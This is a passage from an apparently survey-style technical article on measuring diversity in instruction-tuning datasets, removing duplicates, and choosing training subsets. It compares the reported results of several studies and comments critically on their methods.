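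A tag count is easier to interpret than a distance and comes closer to counting kinds of task, but it rises almost automatically with dataset size. If one query in 5,000 has a certain tag, a random sample of 1,000 queries has an 18% chance of including it, and a sample of 10,000 has an 86% chance. Lu and colleagues found that larger datasets were generally more diverse, but part of that is because larger samples include more rare tags. Tag counts can only separate breadth from size when the datasets being compared have the same number of items.

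The measure also counts a tag as fully covered if it appears once, but dropping rare tags removes the unusual requests that a dataset is most likely to miss. Lu and colleagues report that models trained on more diverse and complex datasets did better on AlpacaEval, but those datasets also differed in size and in who wrote the responses.

### Gradients

Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, measure how differently the items would change a model. The gradient of an item's loss is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that shows how the loss changes as that parameter changes. Training on item *z* changes the loss on another item *z′* by an amount roughly proportional to the dot product of their gradients:

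fall in loss on z′ ≈ constant × ( gradient for z · gradient for z′ )

Two training examples with nearly the same gradient change the model in nearly the same way, even if one is about apples and the other about trains.

G-Vendi measures diversity in four steps. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, computes the gradient for each prompt and its response. Each gradient is scaled to length 1. A random projection then shrinks it from hundreds of millions of numbers to 1,024 while roughly preserving the dot products. The G-Vendi score is the order-1 Vendi score of the projected gradients.

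To test it, Jung and colleagues generated 1.5 million items each for maths and for natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). They drew 300 subsets with different levels of diversity, trained a model on each, and measured performance on seven out-of-distribution benchmarks per task. The table gives the rank correlation between each diversity measure and that performance, where 1 means the two orders match exactly.

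| Measure | Maths | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Entropy of reasoning skills, labelled by a language model | 0.81 | not tested |
| Vendi score of embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Average distance between embeddings | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Entropy of word pairs | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Average perplexity (how surprising a language model finds the text) | −0.63 | 0.60 |

Diversity often mattered more than size on these benchmarks, and some varied subsets of 10,000 items beat less varied subsets of 100,000. On new problems like those in the training data, size mattered more and diversity less. This agrees with the conclusion of Havrilla and colleagues' survey.

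Another experiment shows that embeddings can rank datasets in the wrong order. Jung and colleagues made two sets of maths problems by having a model imitate example problems while writing for an invented persona. The first set used 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, so the solution methods varied widely but the settings did not. The second used 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. In subsets of 10,000 items, the first set gave much better out-of-distribution performance, reaching 54.8% of a strong reference model's accuracy against 38.2% for the second. The first set also had a higher G-Vendi score (63.2 against 51.9), but its Vendi score computed from embeddings was lower (22.0 against 24.5).

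This is the largest controlled test of a diversity measure described here, and each comparison kept the size and source of the data the same. However, it covers only maths and language inference. G-Vendi also depends on the response as well as the prompt, so a high score does not show whether the variety came from the prompts or the solutions.

### NovelSum and performance in conversation

Yang and colleagues tested diversity measures on general instruction data. They built 53 datasets of 10,000 items each from a pool of about 396,000 items, drawn from three public collections of conversations and synthetic instructions. They selected items at random, with methods that seek variety, or from a single collection, and made some datasets by duplicating items. They tuned LLaMA-3-8B on each dataset and summed the tuned model's standardized scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. They repeated the experiment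 with Qwen-2.5-7B on 25 datasets.

They concluded that the existing measures had two weaknesses. Distance measures ignored the fact that some regions, such as maths and code, are crowded with items that look alike but teach different things. Measures of coverage ignored how much each item differed from its neighbors. NovelSum combines the two ideas:

1. Take the cosine distance d(x, y) between each item *x* in the dataset and every other item *y*.
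2. Find the ten items in the whole pool that are closest to *y*, and let the density σ(y) be 1 divided by the sum of their distances. Crowded regions get a high density.
3. Multiply the distance by the density raised to the power β, so that Δ(x, y) = σ(y)^β · d(x, y).
4. Rank the other items by how close they are to *x*, with 1 for the closest, and divide each Δ(x, y) by its rank raised to the power α.
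5. Add these values to get the novelty of *x*, then add the novelties of all the items.

Yang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.5. Suppose *x* has only two neighbors. The first is at distance 0.2 and has a density of 1, so Δ is 0.2. The second is at distance 0.8 in a sparser region with a density of 0.25, so Δ is √0.25 × 0.8 = 0.4. The novelty of *x* is 0.2/1 + 0.4/2 = 0.4. If the first neighbor were an exact copy of *x*, the novelty would fall by half, to 0.2, while a plain sum of distances would fall by only a fifth, from 1.0 to 0.8.

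The table gives the correlation of each measure with model performance, as the average of the ordinary (Pearson) and rank (Spearman) correlations.

| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Cluster entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Radius | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Cluster inertia | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Sum of Euclidean distances | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
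| Sum of cosine distances | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Log-determinant | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| vocd-D | −0.30 | −0.31 |

The existing measures did worse with Qwen, and facility location failed almost completely. Its scores with Qwen's embeddings ranged only from 342,000 to 357,000, and a dataset of 5,000 items copied twice scored highest. Vocabulary measures were useless with both models.

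There are good reasons to discount the 0.97 correlation. Yang and colleagues designed NovelSum after seeing which datasets the other measures misjudged, then tested it on the same datasets. They also tried different values of α and β on those datasets, and the correlation depends on both. With LLaMA-3-8B it is 0.55 when α is 0, 0.97 when α is 1 and 0.81 when α is 2. Raising β from 0.5 to 1 lowers the 0.97 to 0.76, and lowers the correlation with Qwen to 0.37. In NovelSum's favor, the settings that gave 0.97 also gave 0.90 with Qwen, close to the best result for any setting there. But the datasets in the Qwen test were drawn from the same pool by mostly the same methods, so the test is only partly independent.

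The correlation between NovelSum and performance also depends on easy cases. Many of the 53 datasets consist of copies, and others come from a single collection, such as instructions written by employees of one company. A developer is more likely to be choosing between several reasonable ways of sampling a pool. Yang and colleagues published averages for seven such methods with LLaMA-3-8B. Across these, performance has a correlation of about 0.75 with NovelSum and about −0.15 with average cosine distance. Across the five methods tested with Qwen, both correlations are about 0.97. These figures are rough because there are so few points, but they suggest that NovelSum's advantage over simpler measures varies by model.

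Copying items increases repetition as well as affecting diversity. Training made three passes over each dataset, so a model tuned on 100 items with 100 copies each was trained on every item 300 times. Its poor performance may come from memorizing those items rather than from training on too few kinds of request.

The results for copies are also inconsistent, with one table giving the LLaMA-3-8B model tuned on 100 distinct items a performance score of −1.35 and another giving it 0.05. In the second table, the model tuned on 5,000 distinct items did worse than the one tuned on 100, which is hard to believe and may mean that some scores are in the wrong rows. With Qwen, models tuned on 5,000 items copied twice and on 10,000 different items were almost equal, winning 82.0% and 81.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval.

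All the datasets have 10,000 items, so the study cannot show how much size a developer should give up for a higher score. GPT-4 judged the responses on both benchmarks, although Yang and colleagues used the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval and found that the models' responses varied little in length. They also assumed that response quality was similar across the datasets, which is doubtful for those drawn from a single source.

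### Diversity of prompts and of responses

Yang and colleagues tested only measures that score whole items. In *From Macro to Micro* (2025, published by the AAAI conference in 2026), Li, Li and colleagues controlled the diversity of prompts and of responses separately. They started with 117,000 prompts from four public collections and had Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron, a large open model tuned by Nvidia, write a new response to each so that quality would be roughly even.

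One study controlled diversity at three levels. For meaning, it sorted texts into about 2,000 clusters by embedding. For tags, it used a version of InsTag with about 5,000 groups of tags. For tokens, it counted the distinct tokens of medium frequency, leaving out very common ones such as articles and very rare ones such as names and typos. It applied each method to prompts and to responses, and typically built seven datasets for each combination, ranging from the lowest achievable diversity to the highest.

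They tuned Llama-2-7B on each dataset of 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 items. Nemotron then compared each tuned model's answers with those of a model tuned on 10,000 random items, using requests from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. A score of 50 means the two models are equally good. The table shows how many points the fitted line rises or falls between the lowest and highest diversity.

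| What varies | 10,000 items | 20,000 items | 30,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, by meaning | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Prompts, by tag | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Prompts, by token | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Responses, by meaning | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Responses, by tag | +3.6 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Responses, by token | +5.4 | +6.7 | +10.1 |

More varied prompts helped when the variety was in meaning or tags, and tags mattered more. The gains shrank as the datasets grew. Size may be substituting for variety, but the lowest possible diversity also rises with size, because a dataset of 30,000 items from this pool has to include more clusters than one of 10,000.

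Models tuned on larger datasets generally did better, but some models tuned on smaller datasets with highly varied response tokens beat those tuned on larger, less varied ones. Li and colleagues report this only for responses, so their results do not show that the same is true of prompts.

They also computed several common diversity measures on the finished datasets and compared them with chat performance. Measures of the prompts alone were generally poor predictors. The best of these at 10,000 items was Self-BLEU, which measures how much the texts overlap in wording, and it had a correlation of only 0.42. Token entropy had correlations of 0.04, 0.13 and 0.25 for prompts at the three dataset sizes, compared with 0.58, 0.62 and 0.76 for responses. The kurtosis of the prompts' token distribution did better at the larger sizes, reaching 0.68 at 30,000 items.

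The strong results for response tokens are hard to interpret. Response length had the highest correlation of all, at 0.73, but the effect of token diversity remained when Li and colleagues rebuilt the datasets with responses of about 500 tokens each. When they counted words instead of the model's own tokens, however, they found no clear effect. If a varied vocabulary were what helped, counting words should have shown an effect too.

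Nemotron both wrote the training responses and judged the tuned models, so a high score may partly mean that a model had learned to write like its judge. Li and colleagues compared 500 of its verdicts with GPT-4 Turbo's and found that only 8% were reversed. They found the same trend with two other judges and on two benchmarks that need no judge. All of these later experiments used datasets that varied response tokens, so the gains from more varied prompts were measured only by Nemotron.

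## How large datasets come to repeat themselves, and how repetition is removed

Adding items to a dataset makes it more diverse only if the new items differ from the old ones, and often they do not. Developers usually build large instruction datasets by repeatedly prompting a language model, merging existing collections, or logging user requests, and all three methods introduce repeats.

### Where the repeats come from

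A language model that starts each session with a blank context has no record of what it wrote before. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, measured the resulting repetition by asking gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, for five ideas at a time until they had 1,000, clearing the conversation between requests. They then counted how many of the last 250 ideas were near-duplicates of one of the first 250, meaning that the two ideas' embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.85.

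The share was 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging, 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 34% for exam questions in introductory biology and computer science. New ideas evidently run out sooner in subjects with fewer obvious things to ask about. The number of clusters of similar ideas stopped growing after about 300 ideas.

These figures depend heavily on the embedding model used to measure similarity. When Lingo and Chhajer re-embedded the same packaging ideas with a different model, the share of near-duplicates at the same threshold fell from 4% to 0.8%. The amount of repetition also depends on the model that generated the text. A filter that removed near-duplicate packaging ideas rejected 5.7% of gpt-5-mini's output and 30.1% of the output of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model.

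Instruction tuning, which trains a model to be a good assistant, probably makes the problem worse. *BARE* (2025) links it to mode collapse, in which a model gives only a few kinds of output to a request that has many good answers. Developers most often use instruction-tuned models to write data because their individual outputs are better.

Another cause of repetition is a small set of starting examples. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3 to expand 175 handwritten tasks into 52,445 instructions with 82,439 items. Each request to GPT-3 contained eight example instructions, six from the handwritten tasks and two that the model had generated earlier. New instructions that passed a filter joined the pool, but three-quarters of the examples in every request still came from the same 175 tasks.

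The developers of Alpaca reused these 175 tasks. So did *Rapidly Developing High-quality Instruction Data and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024), which had them translated into Japanese and used GPT-4 to produce another 52,000 items. Merging datasets built from the same tasks probably adds fewer new topics than their combined size suggests.

Merged collections can also contain the same items under different names. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) combined several maths and code datasets, many of which took problems from the same competitions and websites. Removing every question that appeared word for word inside another eliminated 27.2% of the maths items and 7.5% of the code items. This rule misses any repeat with even one changed word, so the real overlap was probably higher.

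Logged conversations contain repetition because many people want the same things, but they can still be fairly varied. Lu and colleagues measured diversity by tagging the intentions behind each query. They found that OpenChat-v1, a small dataset filtered from ShareGPT's chatbot logs, was one of the most diverse open datasets they examined. The tags identify the kind of request, so they do not show how often users sent the same prompt.

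### Collections that grew faster than their coverage

Lu and colleagues also pooled four open datasets: ShareGPT, the synthetic conversations of UltraChat, and two WizardLM datasets. The WizardLM datasets come from Evol-Instruct, a method in which a model rewrites existing prompts into more complex ones. One starts from Alpaca's prompts and the other, judging by its name, from ShareGPT's, so the pool probably contains rewrites of its own prompts.

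The pool had 306,044 items and 6,398 tags. A random sample of 6,000 items, about 2% of the pool, contained 71.9% of the tags, so the other 300,000 items added only about 1,800. This is partly because Lu and colleagues had discarded the rarest tags. The average remaining tag appeared on about 214 items in the pool, so a 2% sample was bound to include most of them. The other items may have included rare requests that the remaining tags could not describe, but they added few new common ones.

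Self-Instruct tests the effect of dataset size more directly. Wang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on subsets of their data and had people rate the responses to 252 new instructions about everyday uses such as email and programming. Ratings rose with the number of instructions but almost levelled off after 16,000, although the full dataset was more than three times that size. On the academic tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, the gains levelled off after a few hundred instructions.

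Repetition may not be the only reason. In a check of 200 items, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct, so later items may have added as much noise as information. When Wang and colleagues replaced all the outputs with ones from a stronger model, performance rose by 10%. For this dataset, better responses to the existing prompts improved performance far more than the last 36,000 prompts did.

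Counting verbs and objects gives some idea of how concentrated the instructions were. A parser found a main verb with a direct object, as in "write a story", in 26,559 of them. The 20 most common verbs, each paired with its four most common objects, made up 14% of the whole dataset and more than a quarter of the instructions that could be parsed this way. Wang and colleagues present the same figures as evidence of variety, which is also reasonable, since the remaining instructions took many other forms.

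Growth need not stall, as the continued gains from enlarging the Tülu 3 mixture showed, but that mixture drew on many different sources.

### Exact matches and shared word sequences

The simplest way to remove repetition is to delete identical items. A program computes a hash of each text, a short number that is always the same for the same text, and keeps one item for each hash. Wang and colleagues removed identical items from the Self-Instruct data, as well as items with the same input but different outputs. Items of this second kind can sometimes be useful as extra responses to one prompt.

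Developers of pretraining datasets, which consist mostly of web pages, also look for passages repeated across documents. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a common method that builds an index of the whole dataset and deletes any passage of at least 50 tokens that occurs elsewhere. According to *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), such passages made up 19.4% of the tokens in RealNews, a collection of news articles, and 7.18% of those in C4, a large collection of web text.

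Exact matching fails as soon as someone changes a word, so many developers compare the word sequences in two texts instead. An *n*-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive words. If *A* and *B* are the sets of n-grams in two texts, their Jaccard similarity is:

J = (number of n-grams in both A and B) / (number of n-grams in either)

Calculating this for every pair in a large dataset would take too long. A technique called MinHash estimates it from a short summary of each text:

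1. A hash function turns every n-gram in the text into a number.
2. The program keeps only the smallest number.
3. It repeats this with, say, 100 different hash functions, so that each text has 100 numbers.

Each n-gram in the two texts is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall. The two texts have the same minimum exactly when a shared n-gram produces it, which happens with probability J. If 60 of the 100 numbers match, the estimated similarity is 0.6.

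To avoid comparing every pair, the program can split the 100 numbers into 20 groups of five and compare only texts that match on all the numbers in at least one group. Two texts with similarity J match in this way with probability 1 − (1 − J⁵)²⁰, which is over 99.9% for a similarity of 0.8 and about 0.6% for a similarity of 0.2. The program therefore skips most unrelated pairs but still compares almost all near-copies.

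*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* used a similar technique and found that near-duplicates made up 3.04% of C4 and 13.63% of RealNews, but only 0.39% of a dataset built from Wikipedia. Most groups of near-duplicates in C4 contained only two documents, but one contained 250,933.

MinHash suits long documents better than prompts. *Agent-R²* (2026), which checked its training data for overlap with test material, found that two issues of the same US Treasury publication had a similarity of only 0.36, measured on five-word sequences. A five-word prompt contains just one such sequence, so changing any word reduces the similarity to zero.

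### The ROUGE-L threshold

For instructions, the most widely copied filter is the one in Self-Instruct, which uses a score called ROUGE-L. This is based on the longest common subsequence of two texts, meaning the longest list of words that appear in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of each text that this subsequence covers. If the texts have *a* and *b* words and the subsequence has *c*, it simplifies to:

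ROUGE-L = 2c / (a + b)

Wang and colleagues added a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L score against every existing instruction was below 0.7. Researchers were still using this rule in 2025, when *SeRL*, for example, applied it to prompts that a model writes for its own reinforcement learning. The Japanese dataset also used ROUGE-L, after software split the text into words.

Suppose a dataset contains the prompt "Write a poem about autumn", and a model proposes two more: "Write a poem about winter" and "Compose some autumn verse". The winter prompt asks for something different, while the verse prompt rewords the original request. The winter prompt shares the four-word subsequence "write a poem about" with the original, so its overlap score is 2 × 4 / (5 + 5) = 0.8. The verse prompt shares only the word "autumn", so its score is 2 × 1 / (5 + 4) = 0.22.

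| Proposed prompt | Shared words in order | ROUGE-L | Shared word pairs (Jaccard) | Result of the 0.7 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a poem about winter | 4 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Dropped |
| Compose some autumn verse | 1 | 0.22 | 0.00 | Kept |

The filter drops the prompt on a new topic and keeps the repeated one. It is especially strict with short prompts, because one changed word makes up a large part of them. For the filter to keep both prompts in a pair, two five-word prompts must differ in at least two words, and two 16-word prompts, about the average length of a Self-Instruct instruction, must differ in at least five. Replacing "French" with "Swahili" in a long translation request would not be enough, even though it changes the task considerably.

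Maths and code problems raise the same difficulty because many begin with the same stock phrases. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* found that n-gram overlap flagged different problems as duplicates because they shared an opening or template. It therefore chose its word-for-word rule, accepting that some repeats would remain.

Wang and colleagues adopted the rule to encourage diversity, and it does keep out instructions that nearly copy existing ones. But a dataset that passes the filter may vary much less in topic than in wording.

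### Embedding thresholds and clusters

Comparing embeddings can catch repeats that have no words in common. Lingo and Chhajer give the example of "smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel", whose embeddings are nearly identical. An embedding filter would probably match the two requests for autumn poems. It might also place the winter request close to them, because all three ask for a short poem about a season, and whether it is kept would then depend on the similarity threshold.

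In *Agent-R²*, a paraphrase of a prompt from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the original, while the closest different prompt in the benchmark averaged 0.46. Many thresholds would therefore separate paraphrases from different prompts in that benchmark. The threshold mattered much more for Lingo and Chhajer, whose generated ideas were all about one subject. Their system accepted 869 of roughly 1,000 packaging ideas at a threshold of 0.80, 950 at 0.85, 994 at 0.90 and 999 at 0.95.

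Comparing all pairs is again the practical obstacle, because a million prompts form about 500 billion pairs. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) explains that SemDeDup, a 2023 method, reduces the search by clustering the embeddings first, then removes items that lie close together. If the million prompts fell into 1,000 equal clusters, comparing only the pairs within each cluster would take about 500 million comparisons, a thousandth as many. Duplicates that fell into different clusters would be missed.

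Embedding filters can also produce false positives. The paper that rejected n-gram overlap for maths and code also rejected embedding distance, because it too marked different problems as duplicates. Two algebra questions with different numbers or a different final step can be very close in overall meaning.

The order of the data can also affect the result. A filter that goes through a dataset once and rejects anything too similar to an item it has already accepted keeps whichever duplicate comes first. Unless the developer sorts the data by quality beforehand, the filter may discard the better response.

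### What removal did to trained models

Most evidence on removing duplicates comes from pretraining. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* summarises early findings that deduplication reduced memorisation of training text, overlap between training and test data, and training cost. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, stayed about the same, so the gains were more in efficiency and safety than in ability.

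Overlap between training and test data can make a model look better than it is. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* reports that 4.6% of the documents in C4's validation set and 14.35% of those in RealNews's had a near-duplicate in the training set. Developers use validation sets to check a model during training. A model that had memorised the duplicated documents would score well on them, so removing the duplicates could lower its score without making the model worse.

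*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) trained small models on 100 million tokens of C4, with and without extra deduplication, and tested them on ordinary C4 text. The models trained on deduplicated data had a higher loss, possibly because the test text had not gone through the same deduplication and so was more like the ordinary training data. The best number of passes over the data was 59 in both cases, which suggests that removing duplicates did not change how much the models could learn from repeated passes.

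In larger experiments, *FineWeb2* (2025) trained separate models for a set of test languages on 350 billion tokens, before and after MinHash had reduced each group of near-duplicates to one document. Deduplication generally improved performance, but some languages showed little or no gain, and the size of a language's dataset did not explain which. Restoring some duplicates, based on how many copies each document originally had, helped even in languages where removal had done little. A document that many websites copy may be better than average, so the number of copies can indicate quality.

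*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes that duplicates increase the weight of whatever they contain, which can be helpful if the content is valuable. But it also reports a study in which more aggressive deduplication gave better models. According to the survey, the more copies of an item there are, the better a model memorises it, and this effect is stronger in larger models.

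The evidence on instruction data is thinner and mixed. Yang and colleagues' Qwen model did about as well when trained on 5,000 items copied twice as on 10,000 different ones, so removing the copies would have saved training time but probably not improved the model.

Lingo and Chhajer trained classifiers to predict the category of each generated idea, and their results show that a strict similarity filter can do harm. For exam questions, loosening the similarity threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 raised the number of training examples from 54 to 164, and the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0% to 100%) rose from 12.7% to 44.9%. For packaging, the looser threshold lowered the score from 30.5% to 14.2%, but the classifier also had to distinguish 22 categories instead of nine, and its training set shrank from 760 examples to 328. The experiment shows that when data is scarce, having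 too few examples can hurt a classifier more than keeping similar ones, but too many things changed at once to identify the best threshold.

### Preventing repetition during generation

Filtering can only choose among the prompts a model has already written, so a developer who wants more variety has to change what the model writes.

One option is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less probable words more often. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that this increases variation but reduces other aspects of quality, as do prompts that describe different scenarios. *BARE* tested prompting methods on a request to generate emails and found that they did not meaningfully improve the diversity of the data or the accuracy of models trained on it. Its own method, which combines a pretrained model that has not been instruction-tuned with one that has, produced more varied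 data without lowering quality and improved the models trained on that data.

Another option is to rewrite real examples. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) had a model rewrite real online messages to remove toxic content, then compared 10,000 rewritten messages with 10,000 fully synthetic conversations. The rewritten messages were much more diverse than the synthetic conversations and slightly more diverse than the originals. The synthetic conversations formed several dense clusters, while the real messages and their rewrites did not. However, the method can only be as broad as its source. Havrilla and colleagues find that many generation methods get their diversity by starting from a large set of examples, and that most of the methods' other steps aim at quality.

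Developers can also give the model a list of topics. UltraChat's developers designed a varied set of concepts and entities by hand and had ChatGPT hold conversations about them. UltraChat ranks among the most diverse open datasets in Lu and colleagues' analysis, but the datasets differ in size, so the ranking cannot show how much the topic list helped.

In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no topics or starting examples. Because the model had been trained on conversations in this format, it continued with a plausible user request. The model then responded to each request, producing 4 million request-response pairs.

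To check coverage, Xu and colleagues projected the prompts' embeddings onto a two-dimensional plot. The area covered by Magpie-Pro, one of their datasets, included the areas covered by Alpaca, an Evol-Instruct dataset and UltraChat. This suggests a wider range of topics, though such plots distort distances and are a poor guide to how evenly the prompts are spread. Over half of Magpie-Pro's prompts were requests for information. Xu and colleagues consider the mix of tasks realistic, but removing the starting examples clearly did not make it even. They still had to filter out repeats, using each prompt's distance to its nearest neighbor.

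A persona is a short description of an invented person, such as a nurse or a chess coach, for whom the model writes a prompt. Lambert and colleagues released persona-based datasets for competition maths, school maths, Python and instructions with precise constraints. Removing this data from the Tülu 3 mixture lowered the IFEval score, but some of the data used the same kinds of constraint as IFEval, so the drop doesn't show that the personas themselves added useful variety.

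The persona experiment by Jung and colleagues is more informative and less encouraging. Adding example problems helped much more than adding personas, so for maths a longer list of personas is a poor substitute for a wider range of problems. Personas might help more with requests such as letters or travel plans, where a good answer depends on who is asking.

Lingo and Chhajer tried to steer the model during generation. Before each batch, their system listed the ten most recent ideas to avoid, named five from the most crowded regions, and pointed out categories with few ideas. It also rotated through four strategies, including reversing an assumption behind recent ideas and borrowing from an unrelated industry. An embedding filter then rejected near-duplicates, and another filter dropped ideas the model itself rated as obvious.

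Steering reduced the share of ideas that the near-duplicate filter rejected from 30.1% to 11.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 5.7% to 5.0% with gpt-5-mini. The evidence that the surviving ideas were more varied is weaker. In one run, full steering gave 18 clusters of ideas and the near-duplicate filter alone gave nine. But cluster counts varied greatly between runs of the same method, ranging from 2 to 17 without any steering or filtering. When Lingo and Chhajer allowed clusters as small as three ideas, instead of five, unsteered generation averaged 32.7 clusters and the full system averaged 19.7.

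Part of the problem is that the system relied on the model's own labels to find categories with few ideas. In the packaging data, the model used 707 category labels, but a run produced only about 950 accepted ideas. That is little more than one idea per label, so nearly every category looks short of ideas.

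## Choosing a subset: spread, fit or chance

After removing near-copies, a developer may still have a million items and want to train on only ten thousand. The developer can choose items that differ from one another as much as possible, or items that resemble the tasks the model will face. Choosing at random takes the least work, and researchers have found it surprisingly hard to beat.

### Procedures that spread the choice

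Farthest-point selection, also called k-center greedy selection, works on embeddings:

1. Start with one or more chosen items.
2. For every other item, find the distance to its nearest chosen item.
3. Add the item for which this distance is largest.
4. Update the distances and repeat until the budget runs out.

Suppose six prompts lie along a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 20, and the developer starts with the prompt at 0. The procedure adds 20, then 10, then 2, so it reaches all three groups before taking a second prompt from any of them. Measuring every distance from 0 and taking the three farthest prompts would give 20, 11 and 10, two of which are neighbors.

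Full farthest-point selection needs a lot of memory on a large pool. DiverseEvol (2023) runs it in rounds, recomputing the embeddings each time with the model tuned so far. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, applied DiverseEvol to a pool of more than a million items. Storing every distance would have taken over a terabyte, so they chose each round's items all at once, which they acknowledge may have weakened the method.

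Farthest-point selection also favors outliers, which may be rare requests or garbled text. DEITA, another 2023 method, guards against this by scoring every item for complexity and quality, then applying the embedding filter from the previous section, starting with the highest-scoring items.

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, found that such filters do not necessarily make a subset much more diverse and compared them to deduplication. A minimum distance rules out close neighbors but does not fill gaps. In the example above, a minimum distance of 1.5 would allow a subset of 0, 2 and 10, which does not reach 20.

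A developer can also sort the pool into clusters and take the same number of items from each. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) describes a method called Cherry that starts this way, taking ten items from each of 100 clusters and training a preliminary model on those 1,000 items. That model then scores the whole pool by instruction-following difficulty (IFD), which is its loss on a response with the instruction divided by its loss on the response alone. Cherry keeps the items with the highest scores, so its final subset may be much less evenly spread across the clusters than the first 1,000 items.

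*Diversity Measurement and Subset Selection for Instruction Tuning Datasets* uses a determinantal point process, a random procedure in which a set's chance of selection depends on the determinant of its similarity matrix, so near-copies rarely appear together. The process can also account for the quality of each item.

### QDIT's mix of diversity and quality

Bukharin and colleagues designed QDIT (Quality-Diversity Instruction Tuning) to control diversity and quality together. Its diversity score *d* is facility location with similarities in place of distances, so it adds up how similar each item in the pool is to the closest chosen item, and higher is better. The value of adding item *a* to a chosen set *A* is:

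f(a | A) = (1 − α) · d(a | A) + α · q(a)

Here d(a | A) is the amount by which adding *a* raises d, q(a) is the item's quality score, and α is a number from 0 to 1. At each step QDIT adds the item with the highest f. It ignores diversity when α = 1 and quality when α = 0. A classic result guarantees that when α = 0, this greedy procedure reaches at least about 63% of the highest possible d.

Suppose a pool has six translation requests, three requests for poems and one question about chess. Similarity is 1 between prompts of the same kind and 0 between prompts of different kinds. Choosing a translation request first raises d by 6. After that, a poem request would add 3, the chess question would add 1 and another translation request would add nothing. If the second translation request has a quality of 5 and the poem request a quality of 2, then with α = 0.3 the poem request scores higher, 2.7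 to 1.5. With α = 0.7 the translation request scores higher, 3.5 to 2.3.

Bukharin and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on subsets of five pools. They compared QDIT with random selection and with selection by quality alone. A reward model scored the tuned models' responses to test prompts, and the table gives each model's mean score over all its responses and over its worst 10%.

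| Pool and subset | Mean: random | Mean: quality | Mean: QDIT | Worst 10%: random | Worst 10%: quality | Worst 10%: QDIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat, 10,000 of 1.3 million | 6.22 | 6.96 | 6.99 | 2.62 | 3.41 | 3.50 |
| LMSYS-Chat, 10,000 of 1 million | 6.18 | 7.07 | 7.00 | 2.58 | 3.39 | 3.55 |
| Mixed, 10,000 of 270,000 | 5.44 | 6.14 | 6.28 | 2.26 | 2.97 | 3.05 |
| Alpaca, 3,000 of 52,000 | 5.49 | 5.63 | 5.66 | 2.11 | 2.31 | 2.51 |
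| Dolly, 1,000 of 15,000 | 4.63 | 5.39 | 5.50 | 1.47 | 2.08 | 2.23 |

Compared with selection by quality alone, QDIT raised the mean score by about 0.05 on average and the worst 10% of scores by about 0.14. Bukharin and colleagues think a more varied dataset makes a model less likely to fail on an unfamiliar instruction, which fits the idea that coverage matters most for unusual requests. The version published in 2024 adds that the gain in robustness across datasets was statistically significant.

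Selecting by quality seems to matter far more, because it raised the mean by about 0.65 over random selection. But on every dataset except Alpaca, the reward model that scored quality was trained on the same kind of preference data as the one that judged the results, and was apparently the same model. On Alpaca, where ChatGPT scored quality, the gain was only 0.14. The larger gains on the other datasets may therefore partly reflect training on examples that the judge would already score highly.

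Anthropic's Claude 2 also judged the responses against those of a model tuned on all of Alpaca. Here QDIT beat quality selection by about 4% overall and 6% on the hardest prompts, so its advantage on difficult prompts stood out less. The best results usually came with α between 0.5 and 0.9. Performance dropped considerably at α = 0.1, which puts too little weight on quality, and at α = 1, which puts none on diversity.

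### Random selection from large pools

Xia and colleagues tested six selection methods on two pools. OpenHermes2.5 has about a million items from 16 sources, and the English part of WildChat has more than 440,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. They used each method to choose 10,000 items, made five random selections of the same size, and tuned Qwen2-7B and Llama3-8B on each subset. The table gives average scores on tests of reasoning, maths, code, knowledge and instruction following. Brackets show the lowest and highest scores from the five random selections.

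| Selection | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | OpenHermes, Llama3 | WildChat, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.1 (57.0–59.3) | 53.0 (51.6–54.0) | 59.2 (58.5–59.6) | 53.4 (52.8–54.4) |
| DiverseEvol (farthest points) | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
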